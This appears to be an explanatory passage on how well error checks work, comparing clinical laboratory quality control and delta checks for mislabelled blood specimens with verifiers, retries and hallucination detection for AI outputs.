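The limits for red cell volume at Bellvitge caught only four of twelve mislabelled specimens, fewer than expected from the 69% in the table. With so few specimens, the difference may be partly due to chance, but hospital patients probably also vary more than the index allows for, which widens the limits.

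The same reasoning applies if an AI system files one patient's letter under another patient's name. If the letter includes height, comparing it with the last record will expose the mistake, because height is nearly constant in an adult and differs between adults. Pulse rate would be much less useful.

### How large a fault must be

With control samples, the question is how far an analyser must drift before a rule raises an alarm. Even a perfectly working analyser gives a control value more than two standard deviations from the mean 4.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of several values falls outside is 1 − 0.954ⁿ for n controls, which gives 8.9% for two and 13% for three. (Westgard gives about 14% for three.)

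Wider limits reduce these false alarms but also miss more faults. Suppose a fault raises all results by two standard deviations. A control value now has to be only one standard deviation above its new average to break the 1-3s rule, but this happens just 16% of the time. A power curve shows this probability for every size of fault. The table gives some points on the curves for two rules, each with one control measurement:

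| Shift, in standard deviations | Alarm under 1-2s | Alarm under 1-3s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |

A rule with a 16% chance of detecting a fault in each run can still catch one that persists, after about six runs on average. By then the laboratory has released several runs of shifted results. A check on single outputs has only one chance to catch each wrong output.

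Every rule trades missed faults against false alarms, so a fair comparison has to consider both. One way is to vary a rule's limit and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate, which gives an ROC curve. The better kind of rule has the higher curve. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) does this for an analyser with an allowable error of four standard deviations. The fault is a shift of 2.35 standard deviations, at which about 5% of patients' results exceed the allowable error. All the rules use two measurements of the same control material.

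| Condition for an alarm | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one value beyond 3 standard deviations (1-3s) | 44.9% | 0.5% |
| 1-3s, or both values beyond 2 on the same side (2-2s) | 59.3% | 0.6% |
| At least one value beyond 2.12 | 83.2% | 6.6% |
| Both values beyond 1.01 on the same side | 82.5% | 4.9% |
| Mean of the two values beyond 1.47 | 89.4% | 3.8% |

The rule in the last row catches more faults than the two above it and raises fewer false alarms. Averaging two values reduces their random scatter by a factor of √2 but leaves the shift unchanged, so the shift stands out more. By the same formulas, a mean rule with the same false-alarm rate as the combined Westgard rule in the second row would catch about 72% of these faults instead of 59%. But laboratories rarely use mean rules, perhaps because the Westgard rules were easier to apply by hand.

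In *Precision quality control*, Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023) compared the Westgard rules with an even simpler alternative, a single fixed limit. They simulated an analyser that shifts at random and can shift again before anyone finds the fault, and they varied the limit from 1.5 to 5 standard deviations. For the same risk of missed errors, the Westgard rules raised slightly fewer false alarms, but only when the allowable error was less than about three standard deviations, and the advantage disappeared at four. This result depends on an assumption about how analysers drift, and they acknowledge that very little is known about that.

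The best point on a trade-off curve depends on how common faults are and how much harm a missed fault and a false alarm each do. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* assumes a fault in one run in 100 and values catching it at 50 times the harm of a false alarm, numbers it describes as made up. There are then 99 good runs for every bad one, and 99 divided by 50 is 1.98. The laboratory should therefore narrow the limit until the next small step would add less than 1.98 percentage points of detection for each extra percentage point of false alarms. The last three rows of the table show the points that meet this condition. The traditional preference for under 1% false alarms makes sense only if faults are very rare or missing one does little harm.

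### Rare errors

The share of flags that are right, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common errors are. Consider a check that detects 90% of wrong outputs and flags 1% of correct ones, applied to 100,000 outputs:

| | 1 output in 10 is wrong | 1 output in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 900 | 999 |
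| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs released | 1,000 | 10 |

The check is the same in both columns. If an organisation switches to a much more accurate AI model and keeps its checks, reviewers who used to find an error in nine in ten held outputs will find one in only about one in twelve. They may reasonably start to approve held outputs without much thought, and then the check no longer protects anyone. For half of the held outputs to contain an error when the model makes one error in 1,000 outputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

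Whether 8% is too low depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with an unnecessary review. If it does 50 times as much, any output with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being wrong (about 2%) is worth reviewing. Laboratories accept low positive predictive values for similar reasons. But the check does less good in the table's second case, where it prevents 90 errors rather than 9,000 for about the same number of unnecessary reviews.

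This calculation also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. As models improve, the obvious mistakes may disappear first. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites research in which stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. If one output in 1,000 were wrong and the detection rate fell to 50%, only about 5% of flagged outputs would contain errors.

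Rare errors also make it harder to measure how well a check works. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a person examines 1,000 outputs at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors. Finding 100 natural errors to measure a detection rate would mean examining about 100,000 outputs. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a related result about calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. To detect a calibration error about as large as the model's error rate, an auditor needs a number of labelled cases that grows at least in proportion to one divided by that rate. Planting errors can make up for the shortage of natural ones, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

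### Combining checks

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they share their blind spots, so that every error that fools one also fools the other, the second check adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. For cases in between, Han's formula gives a joint miss rate of

4% + 16% × correlation,

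where the correlation describes how strongly the two verdicts on the same error go together. At a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses 8.8%, more than twice as much as independent checks would.

The gap grows with the number of checks. In Han's main example, half of all answers are wrong, each check by itself passes 30% of the wrong answers, no check rejects a correct answer, and the correlation is 0.3.

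| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The later checks catch so few errors because the errors that reach them have already passed the earlier ones. The first check passes 30% of the errors, the second passes 51% of those that are left, and the fifth passes 74% of those that reach it. If some errors pass every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind can reduce the error rate only so far. For example, if half of the answers are wrong to begin with and 5% of the errors are undetectable, at least 4.8% of accepted answers will be wrong however many checks the system adds.

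Extra checks can do harm because they also reject correct outputs. Ten independent checks with a false alarm rate of 1% each will hold almost 10% of correct outputs. In an example from Han, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but some wrong answers are certain to pass every check and almost no correct answers are. A few checks in a row raise the share of accepted answers that are correct, but a very long series rejects nearly all the correct answers and accepts mostly wrong ones.

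*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains when the results of successive checks can be multiplied together. A person questions a language model about a claim and keeps a running score. Each passed check multiplies the score by one divided by an upper bound on the chance that this check passes a false claim. With a bound of 20%, every pass multiplies the score by five, and three passes bring it to 125. A person who accepts the claim once the score reaches 100 will accept a false claim at most 1% of the time, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. The bound is the difficult part because it has to hold for false claims that have survived all the earlier checks. In Han's example, someone who assumed a miss rate of 30% for every check would have a score of 412 after five passes, but the evidence justifies only about 20.

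Han therefore advises making checks differ from each other and from the model that wrote the answer, for example by using a different family of models or a different source of evidence. Experiments have found that different AI models often make the same errors, so a second model may be a less independent check than it appears. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic research with AI agents, describes a method in which one model proposes results and another tries to refute them, and acknowledges that a false intermediate step both accept would pass unnoticed. In the earlier example of the misread weight, only the comparisons with the letter and with the clinic's last record use evidence from outside the model's output.

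### Errors that satisfy every rule

Suppose a report describes 100 patients, 60 in one treatment group and 40 in the other, and a model extracts 70 and 30. The numbers add up to 100, both lie within any sensible range, and percentages calculated from them will also be consistent. No rule that looks only at these figures can detect the error, because 70 and 30 could be right. Running the rules again or adding more of the same kind does not help. Finding the error requires the report itself or some other record of the patients.

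Errors that cancel out in a sum would be rare if mistakes in different figures were independent. If each of two figures were off by a random nonzero whole number between −50 and 50, the mistakes would cancel out only once in 100 times. But a model that assigns ten patients to the wrong group raises one figure by ten and lowers the other by ten, so the sum stays the same. The detection rate of a sum check therefore depends on how the errors arise. A test that plants independent random errors in both figures would show a detection rate near 99%, although the same check would catch none of the misassigned patients.

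Errors of this kind also occur outside arithmetic. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a programming task in which a function must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed them all. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out a similar gap in a method that uses Lean to verify a language model's reasoning step by step. Every step can be correct even if the model leaves out a case.

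### Retrying until an output passes

Many AI systems ask the model to try again when an output fails a check. This raises the number of outputs that pass, but it also gives errors the check can't detect more chances to appear. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts at a task are wrong, then out of 1,000 attempts, 500 right answers and 50 wrong ones pass, so 9% of accepted answers are wrong. On a harder task where 95% of attempts are wrong, 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones pass, so 66% of accepted answers are wrong.

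Retrying doesn't change these percentages, but it makes the system release wrong answers more often. The check rejects nine in ten wrong answers whether or not the system retries. With a single attempt at the hard task, the system releases a wrong answer 9.5% of the time and usually holds its output for a person. If it retries until an answer passes, it always releases one, and that answer is wrong 66% of the time.

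Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect with programming tasks. They let models write up to 1,000 programs per task, used a standard set of tests as the check, and then ran a much larger set to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. For many of them, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any check that sometimes passes wrong answers.

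A program accepted on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, because easy tasks tend to pass on the first attempt and hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves 87% of these on any given attempt but only 13% of the hard ones. The check passes all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. The share rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, and with further attempts it approaches 63%, the figure for hard tasks alone. A system could therefore record the number of attempts and send programs accepted on later ones to a person for review.

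Stopping after a few attempts can also be better than continuing. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong accepted program as four times as bad as a correct one is good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. If a wrong program is harmful enough, the model should not attempt the task at all. All this assumes independent attempts, in which the model gets no details of the failed check.

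### A theorem about detecting false statements

The limits so far concern particular checks. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether software can learn from examples to recognise if a language model hallucinates, meaning that it presents false statements as fact.

They describe the problem as a game with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinitely long. Each world consists of the statements that are true in it. An opponent secretly picks one world as the real one and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that each eventually appears. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world, but it isn't told which world is real. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each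 revealed statement, it must answer whether the language model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer is always correct.

The theorem is that a detector can succeed on a list of worlds if and only if a learner could work out, from the same examples, which world is real. A learner that has identified the real world can check the language model's statements against it one by one. Conversely, a learner can use a successful detector to find the real world. The learner discards every world that lacks one of the revealed statements, then presents each remaining world to the detector as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually rejects worlds that contain false statements, and the first world on the list to survive both tests is the real one.

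This equivalence means that detection is usually impossible, because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification usually is. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative". In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which identification is possible. Each world must have a finite set of true statements, called a "tell-tale", such that no other world on the list contains all of them while being only a part of the first world.

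A small example shows why correct examples are not enough. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the language model asserts all of them. In one possible world, every statement is true. For each number n, there is also a world in which only the first n statements are true. The opponent starts revealing statements 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. If all statements are true, the detector must at some point report that the model makes no errors, perhaps after 50 examples. But these 50 examples fit equally well with the world in which only the first 50 statements are true and the model is wrong about the rest, because a true example never shows that another statement is false. The opponent can now repeat the same 50 until the detector changes its verdict, then reveal more until it changes back, and continue like this for ever.

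Detection becomes possible when errors are labelled. In a second version of the game, the opponent goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector can then use a simple rule: it declares that the model hallucinates once it reaches a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce, and until then it declares that the model does not. This works for every list of worlds that the theorem covers, because any false statement the model would produce eventually appears with its label. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors, and language models themselves, on errors that experts have marked.

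Both results are narrower in practice than they sound. The theorem rules out a detector that always reaches a permanently correct verdict on whether a model ever errs, even when an opponent chooses the least helpful examples. It does not rule out a check that catches 90% of wrong outputs. The theorem's detector also has no access to the invoice, letter or patient record behind an output, so the result does not apply to a source check. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as error-free training examples and unlimited computing time, strengthen the negative result because reality is harder. This is true of those two simplifications, but the all-or-nothing standard of success weakens the result because it makes the task harder than it is in practice.

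The positive result also has limits. It requires every statement to receive a correct label eventually, and it gives no way to tell when the detector has finished learning. A model may look faultless for years because nobody has yet labelled the statement it gets wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and whether it could cope with wrong labels. They also ask whether it would be easier to detect only that the share of false statements exceeds some threshold, which is closer to what most users need. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) have since studied a similar relaxation for producing statements rather than checking them. They allow a generator to keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate, and prove that this makes some otherwise impossible tasks possible.

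Wang reaches a similar conclusion about calibration with a shorter argument. A model could give the same answers with the same stated confidence in two worlds, one where that confidence is justified and one where it is far too high. A method that uses only the model's answers and no correct ones, such as asking the model again or asking another model to judge, must give the same estimate of calibration in both worlds, so it is badly wrong in at least one. This, too, is a worst-case result. Agreement between repeated predictions did separate accurate molecular poses from inaccurate ones very well, but the researchers could show this only because they had experimental structures for comparison.

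## Laboratory studies with planted errors

Errors that pass every check usually go unrecorded, so researchers plant errors in old data and count how many a check finds. They swap results between patients to imitate wrong blood in tube, and change a series of results by the same amount or percentage to imitate a faulty analyser.

Real mix-ups are too rare, and too seldom confirmed, to use instead of planted ones. Jackson and Cervinski (2020), in *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks*, cite estimates from 0.03 to 17 per 1,000 specimens. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, cite an estimate of 4.32 per 1,000, of which laboratories notice only 1.15. Suspected mix-ups are hard to prove because the doctor may not know whether the patient could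 have changed that much, the other tubes from the same draw may hold the right patient's blood, and the laboratory has often thrown away the earlier specimen.

### Swapping results between patients

Sürmeli and colleagues used records from a hospital in Detmold, Germany. They studied the complete blood count, a very common test that counts and measures the cells in blood, and proceeded as follows:

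1. They collected 799,721 samples from 154,998 patients. They removed samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, patients with only one sample, and samples that lacked any of nine blood count values. This left 523,844 samples.
2. They paired each sample with the same patient's previous one, if it was no more than 30 days older.
3. They grouped the pairs by ward and 24-hour period. Within each group they picked two patients at random and swapped their newer samples, and they repeated this until about half of the pairs were mix-ups.
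4. For each of the nine values, they subtracted the older result from the newer one.
5. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell swapped pairs from correct ones. They used the first 1,269 days of data for training and the last 316 for testing.

The third step makes the swaps more realistic, since a nurse is more likely to confuse two patients on the same ward than two in different buildings. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also matched patients by department and time. Brendan Graham, a data scientist on the team, uses invented figures to illustrate the effect of a swap in the talk *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix-ups* (2024). In his example, two patients give blood half an hour apart, and the first patient's white cell count has changed by 1.6 since the previous test. When the program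 replaces the new result with the second patient's, the change becomes 9.7.

Many of these studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen mix-up a higher score than a randomly chosen correct pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC doesn't depend on how common errors are, it is convenient for comparing methods, but a laboratory can't work out from it alone how many of its alerts will be false.

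### Rules for a single test

In 2011 Strathmann and two colleagues used simulated mix-ups to test which delta checks are worth running. Straseski reports in *What limits should I use for my delta checks?* that red cell volume had the highest positive predictive value and raised the fewest false alarms, while limits for sodium and potassium were unlikely to find mislabelled specimens. The rules also did not transfer between institutions. Limits for haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, worked poorly at a centre for cancer and transplant patients. Straseski adds that limits for creatinine would not suit a dialysis clinic, where treatment changes the result.

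Sürmeli and colleagues also found red cell volume to be the best single value. It caught 74.5% of the simulated swaps, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. The formula for random swaps in the previous section predicts a similar 72% at that rate. Haemoglobin was clearly weaker, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.89 for red cell volume.

Results for children were worse. Tan, Markus and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children*, reshuffled children's results for 57 laboratory tests and looked for the most accurate limit for each. Even with these limits, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.81. Rules with wider limits quickly missed more mix-ups, and using absolute or percentage changes made little difference. Accuracy correlated poorly with the index of individuality, although in theory the index should predict which tests work. One possible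 reason is that children change in ways the published indices do not reflect. Graham mentions that blood values can fluctuate a lot in babies a few days old.

### Combining many tests

A laboratory could apply a delta check to each of the many results a blood sample usually yields, but every extra check adds false alarms. *An approach to optimize delta checks in test panels* describes a way to limit them by holding a set of results only when more than a certain number of its tests fail. This kept the false alarm rate below 10% but caught only 25% to 45% of mix-ups, and some tests did better on their own.

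Counting failures treats every test as equally informative. Yamashita, Ichihara and Miyamoto (2013), in *A novel weighted cumulative delta-check method*, gave more weight to tests that are stable within a patient. They first put all tests on a common scale based on the reference interval. They then calculated

index = Σ(|change| / s²) / Σ(1 / s²),

where s is the usual size of a change in that test within one patient. In men, s was 0.21 for red cell volume and 1.03 for potassium, so a change in red cell volume counted about 24 times as much as an equally large change in potassium. The team tested the index on mismatched records from the same day. The AUC rose from 0.944 with five tests to 0.976 with eight, and levelled off at about 0.98 from ten tests upwards. Jackson and Cervinski object that a study of this method derived and tested it on the same data, which can make a method look better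 than it is.

Machine-learning models learn from examples how to combine the changes. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews several studies of such models. In 2018, Rosenbaum and Baron took patients who had the same 11 tests twice within 36 hours and swapped some of the newer results between patients. Their best model had an AUC of 0.97 and outperformed delta checks on single tests. In a study by Farrell with six tests, a neural network classified 92% of cases correctly, while 50 laboratory professionals averaged 78%. But half of the cases were swaps, and staff who normally see one mix-up in hundreds or thousands of specimens may judge differently when mix-ups are that common.

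Jackson and Cervinski reported an even higher AUC of 0.994 for a neural network that compared two sets of 14 chemistry results taken less than 36 hours apart. It caught 98.4% of swaps with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. But such pairs made up less than 1% of their data, and performance fell as the interval grew. They had paired every set of results with every other set from the same patient within ten days, then assigned the pairs to training or testing at random. The same blood sample could therefore appear in both, and the network may have performed better partly by learning to recognise individual patients.

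Sürmeli and colleagues split the training and test data by date, although some patients appeared in both periods. They tried every combination of the nine blood count values. The table shows the best combination of each size on the test data. The last column is based on an assumed rate of five mix-ups per 1,000 samples and a threshold that catches 80% of them.

| Values used | AUC | Positive predictive value |
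|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.944 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.956 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.973 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.979 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.979 | 17% |

Going from three values to six raises the AUC by only 0.023 but roughly doubles the positive predictive value. Small differences in AUC near the top of the scale can therefore matter a good deal in practice. Using more than six values brings no clear gain, and the difference between 19% and 17% is well within the margin of error. Three of the nine values are calculated from the others, so they add no independent information.

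When the model with nine values detects 80% of mix-ups, its false alarm rate is about 1.9%. Graham and Master (2025), in *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, estimate from earlier work that only one sample in 3,500 is a mix-up. At that lower rate, about 1% of the nine-value model's alerts would be right instead of 17%.

The Philadelphia team trained its model on data in which half of the results were swaps, then tested it on about 11,000 samples that contained only three, to reflect how rare swaps are. The model estimates the probability that each sample was swapped, and the laboratory sets the threshold for an alert. With a threshold of 95%, the model flagged all three swaps and 61 correct samples, so 5% of its alerts were right. This share rose to almost 9% at a threshold of 99% and to 21% at a still higher one. At thresholds above that, the model began to miss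 one of the three swaps. Clinicians had told the team that alerts would be useful if about 20% of them were right.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) gives the full range of positive predictive values from the team's published study. Depending on the threshold, the values ran from 0.01 to 0.67 for blood counts with a breakdown of white cells by type, and from 0.01 to 0.75 for counts without one.

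Three planted errors are too few to support precise figures. A model that catches all three could have a true detection rate as low as about 29%. With three correct alerts and one false one, the positive predictive value is 75%, and one more false alarm lowers it to 60%. A more reliable method is to measure the detection rate on thousands of swaps and the false alarm rate on thousands of correct pairs, then calculate the positive predictive value for several plausible error rates. Testing with a realistic proportion of errors does, however, let hospital managers easily see how much extra work the alerts would cause.

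### Simulated instrument faults

To study faults in the analyser, researchers can simulate control measurements or alter patients' results. Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, simulated a million control measurements for each size of fault and added the Westgard rules one at a time. The table gives the chance that a measurement breaks at least one of the rules in use.

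| Rules in use | No fault | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD | Shift of 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 0.27% | 2.3% | 15.8% | 50.0% |
| with 2-2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 58.6% |
| with 4-1s | 0.46% | 6.0% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| with 10x | 0.55% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| with R-4s | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |

The 2-2s rule adds the most. R-4s adds almost nothing except false alarms, because it needs one high and one low value, and a shift moves all values in the same direction. It might still detect an increase in random scatter, which Walker and colleagues did not simulate.

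The 10x rule adds little for a different reason. It requires ten values on the same side of the mean, and when the shift is large, another rule usually raises an alarm first. It helps somewhat with a shift of one standard deviation, but Walker and colleagues argue that many shifts of this size are harmless and that investigating them wastes time. A laboratory that agrees could drop both rules and reduce its false alarms by about a quarter.

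Simulations with patients' results usually count how many patients receive a wrong result before the alarm goes off. In *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for six tumour markers, substances in blood that help doctors detect and follow cancer. Most patients have low values and a few have extremely high ones, so an ordinary moving average jumps about even when the analyser is working well. The team tested a neural network that predicts each result from details such as the patient's age, sex, department and diagnosis, with software that monitors the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

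Su and colleagues planted errors of 25% and 50% in both directions, starting at random points in series of 3,000 results. They set each method to raise about one false alarm per 1,000 results. For one marker, the neural network and the ordinary moving average raised about five times as many false alarms as intended, until the team widened their limits. After that, the neural network let through 62% fewer wrong results on average than the ordinary moving average before raising an alarm. Another machine-learning method, which sorts patients into groups before monitoring them, let through 23% more than the ordinary moving average. These averages leave out the slowest of the ten trials for each error, so they give little information about the worst delays.

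Yilmaz and colleagues tested their moving percentage of failed delta checks on one week of creatinine results. A delta check fails if a patient's result has changed by more than 19%. The software takes the last 20 patients with an earlier result, counts each failed rise as +1 and each failed fall as −1, and divides the sum by 20. It raises an alarm when the answer is above 35% or below −30% three times in a row.

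A planted error of 15% is below the 19% limit but can still push results over it. If a patient's creatinine has really risen by 5%, an analyser that reads 15% too high will show a rise of almost 21%. The method detected 96% of the planted errors, after a median of 34 patients for upward errors and 29 for downward errors. It also raised an alarm in 8 of 55 error-free batches of about 100 results, or roughly one false alarm a day. Even without planted errors, 17% of the delta checks failed, although the formula behind the limit allows for only 1%. The team chose and tested the alarm limits on the same week of data, so the method may perform less well in other weeks.

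None of this helps much with isolated errors. In a study that Lorde and colleagues describe, Duan and colleagues compared six methods of monitoring patients' results, and none was good at finding random errors in individual results. A laboratory still depends on checks of individual results to find those errors.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

In a random swap, any patient's blood can end up in any tube, but real mix-ups are more likely between patients in neighbouring beds. These patients may have similar illnesses and treatment, and they are harder to tell apart. If the patients on one ward differ only half as much as patients in general, the formula from the previous section shows that red cell volume catches about 45% of swaps, instead of 69% at the same false alarm rate. Sürmeli and colleagues reduce this problem by swapping within a ward and a day, but they do not know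 how much the choice of swapping method affects the results and recommend studying it.

Rules may catch far fewer real mix-ups than planted ones. In Detmold, the best rule for red cell volume caught about three quarters of the planted mix-ups, whereas Bellvitge's limits caught only four of twelve real ones. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals used different limits and had different patients.

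The supposedly correct data also contain real errors that nobody noticed. If a model flags one, the researchers count it as a false alarm. If 3 in 1,000 of the unswapped pairs in Detmold were mix-ups and the model flagged 80% of them, these would make up about one in eight of its apparent false alarms. For a better model with an apparent false alarm rate of only 0.3%, such mix-ups could account for most of the false alarms, and the study would seriously underestimate the model.

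The Detmold study also made the task easier than it is in practice by leaving out samples taken soon after a transfusion, because a transfusion can change a patient's blood count as much as a mix-up would. In the *Clinical Chemistry Podcast*, Farrell compared training on tens of thousands of planted mix-ups to giving a model thousands of years of human experience. But the planted mix-ups include only the kinds that the program creates.

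Simulated instrument faults are also simpler than many real ones. They usually begin suddenly and change every result by the same amount or percentage. In the magnesium case in Dallas, the fault affected specimens differently, so some results were within the permitted error while others were far too high. A method that detects a steady shift of 15% after 30 patients might need more or fewer patients to detect a fault like that.

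Graham and Master tested their model indirectly on real errors. Their hospital had introduced barcode scanning, in which staff scan the patient's wristband and the tube when they take blood. This is known to reduce mix-ups, so a model that detects real ones should raise fewer alerts afterwards. The share of samples it flagged did fall. This supports the model, but it doesn't show which alerts were right or how many mix-ups the model missed. Staff can only learn which alerts are right by following up individual samples, as they did in a hospital trial by Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection*. In that trial, 12 of 110 suspicious samples proved to be mix-ups.

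## What the checks find in working laboratories

Delta checks look much less effective in working laboratories than in studies with planted errors. One reason is that the number of faults staff find depends partly on how closely they examine the results that the checks hold for review.

### What staff find after a delta alert

*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) reports what happened after 6,541 delta alerts in 49 laboratories. The alerts arose in 4,505 testing episodes, because one specimen can set off several. Most of the changes were real. Illness or another change in the body explained 32.7% of the episodes, and treatment and transfusion explained many of the rest. (The published counts for treatment and transfusion, 1,318 and 846 episodes, amount to 29% and 19%, but the abstract gives 19.2% and 9.9%.) Faults in the specimen or the measurement were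 far less common.

| Fault | Episodes | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Interference, for example from haemolysis | 77 | 1.7% |
| Contamination | 62 | 1.4% |
| Clotted specimen | 51 | 1.1% |
| Mislabelled specimen | 12 | 0.3% |
| Fault in the measurement | 5 | 0.1% |
| Other | 27 | 0.6% |

These faults account for 234 episodes, or about 5%. Laboratories first adopted delta checks to find misidentified specimens, yet staff found only about one for every 375 episodes. In 55.8% of episodes the laboratory reported the results without change or comment, and in 3.0% it did not report them.

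Some of the results that went out unchanged may have been wrong, because many investigations were brief. In the median laboratory, staff reviewed the patient's clinical details in 38% of episodes, repeated the test in 25% and did nothing in 15%. They almost never went back to the previous specimen, although Ford (2015), who interviewed two of the survey's authors for *CAP Today*, reports that 23.8% of the testing problems lay there. When laboratories asked for fresh blood, the new result still differed from the old one in 69% of cases. Either the patient had changed or the old result was wrong, and only checking the old specimen could show which. A delta check on AI outputs has the same weakness if people assume that the stored output is correct.

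The median laboratory had three alerts per 1,000 tests, and the rate ranged from 0.3 at the 10th percentile to 8 at the 90th. At the median rate, a university hospital that performs two million tests a year would have 6,000 alerts in about 4,100 episodes, or 11 episodes a day. If the hospital matched the survey average, staff would find a testing fault about four times a week and a mislabelled specimen about once a month. If each episode took ten minutes, they would spend more than 60 hours for each mislabelled specimen they found.

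Staff understandably skip some alerts. They took some action on 86% of those for potassium and haemoglobin but only 47% of those for glucose, which often changes for harmless reasons. In a tenth of the laboratories, according to Ford, staff left almost 80% or more of alerts uninvestigated. Such a laboratory still has the work of running an alert system but gets little benefit from it. It could instead drop the rules that seldom find a problem. Investigated alerts revealed a problem 14% of the time for potassium and 11.9% for sodium, but only 2.5% for creatinine. These percentages cover all testing faults together, however. Creatinine was one of the best tests for detecting mislabelled specimens at Bellvitge, so a laboratory that dropped its creatinine rule might miss some of the rarest and most dangerous errors.

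About 70% of episodes involved a single alert. When there were more, staff took more action and found more problems, partly because a fault in the sample tends to affect many results. If the blood belongs to another patient or a drip has diluted it, most of the tests measure the wrong thing, whereas a meal may change only the glucose. But several alerts also make staff look harder, which alone would lead them to find more faults. The survey can't separate the two effects.

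Results may enter a patient's chart even after several alerts. *The Delta Check in Action* (Straseski, 2011) describes a serious incident at one hospital in which a patient's chemistry results and blood count both set off delta alerts. Someone phoned a nurse about the alert for red cell volume, the nurse acknowledged it, and the results went into the chart.

Many laboratories do not use delta checks. In a Croatian survey, *The concurrence of the current postanalytical phase management with the national recommendations*, 70 of 118 laboratories (59%) did not use them. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro cite estimates that only 25% to 40% of laboratories with autoverification use delta checks, and they attribute this to the cost of setting and testing the limits.

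### How laboratories catch mislabelled specimens

Delta checks find few mislabelled specimens partly because staff catch most of them earlier. In *Identification errors involving clinical laboratories*, Valenstein, Raab and Walsh (2006) asked 120 laboratories to record every identification error they found in five weeks. Staff caught 85% of the errors before releasing a result, and a quarter of the laboratories caught more than 95%. Errors found after release affected 55 in every million tests. The laboratories reported 345 events in which an error harmed or inconvenienced a patient, about one for every 18 errors, and most caused no lasting damage.

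According to *Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006), staff catch most of these errors when the tube arrives. They compare two identifiers on the tube, such as name and date of birth, with those on the request form, and cancel the test if they differ. Much like a source check, this compares two records and does not involve the test result. Delta checks are the second most common way to catch these errors, and they matter most when the label and the form match but the blood came from someone else.

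Astion describes such a case. A man was in hospital for a knee operation, and the person who drew his blood put another patient's labels on the tubes. The hospital required a nurse or doctor to verify the patient's identity and initial the label, but a nurse who had not been at the bedside initialled it. The request form probably carried the same wrong name, so the check on arrival found no mismatch. Later that morning a technician noticed a large change in the other patient's haemoglobin and traced the mistake. One of the tubes was for matching blood for transfusion, where a mix-up can kill. If the two men had had similar haemoglobin, or the other patient had had no earlier result, the delta check would not have raised an alert.

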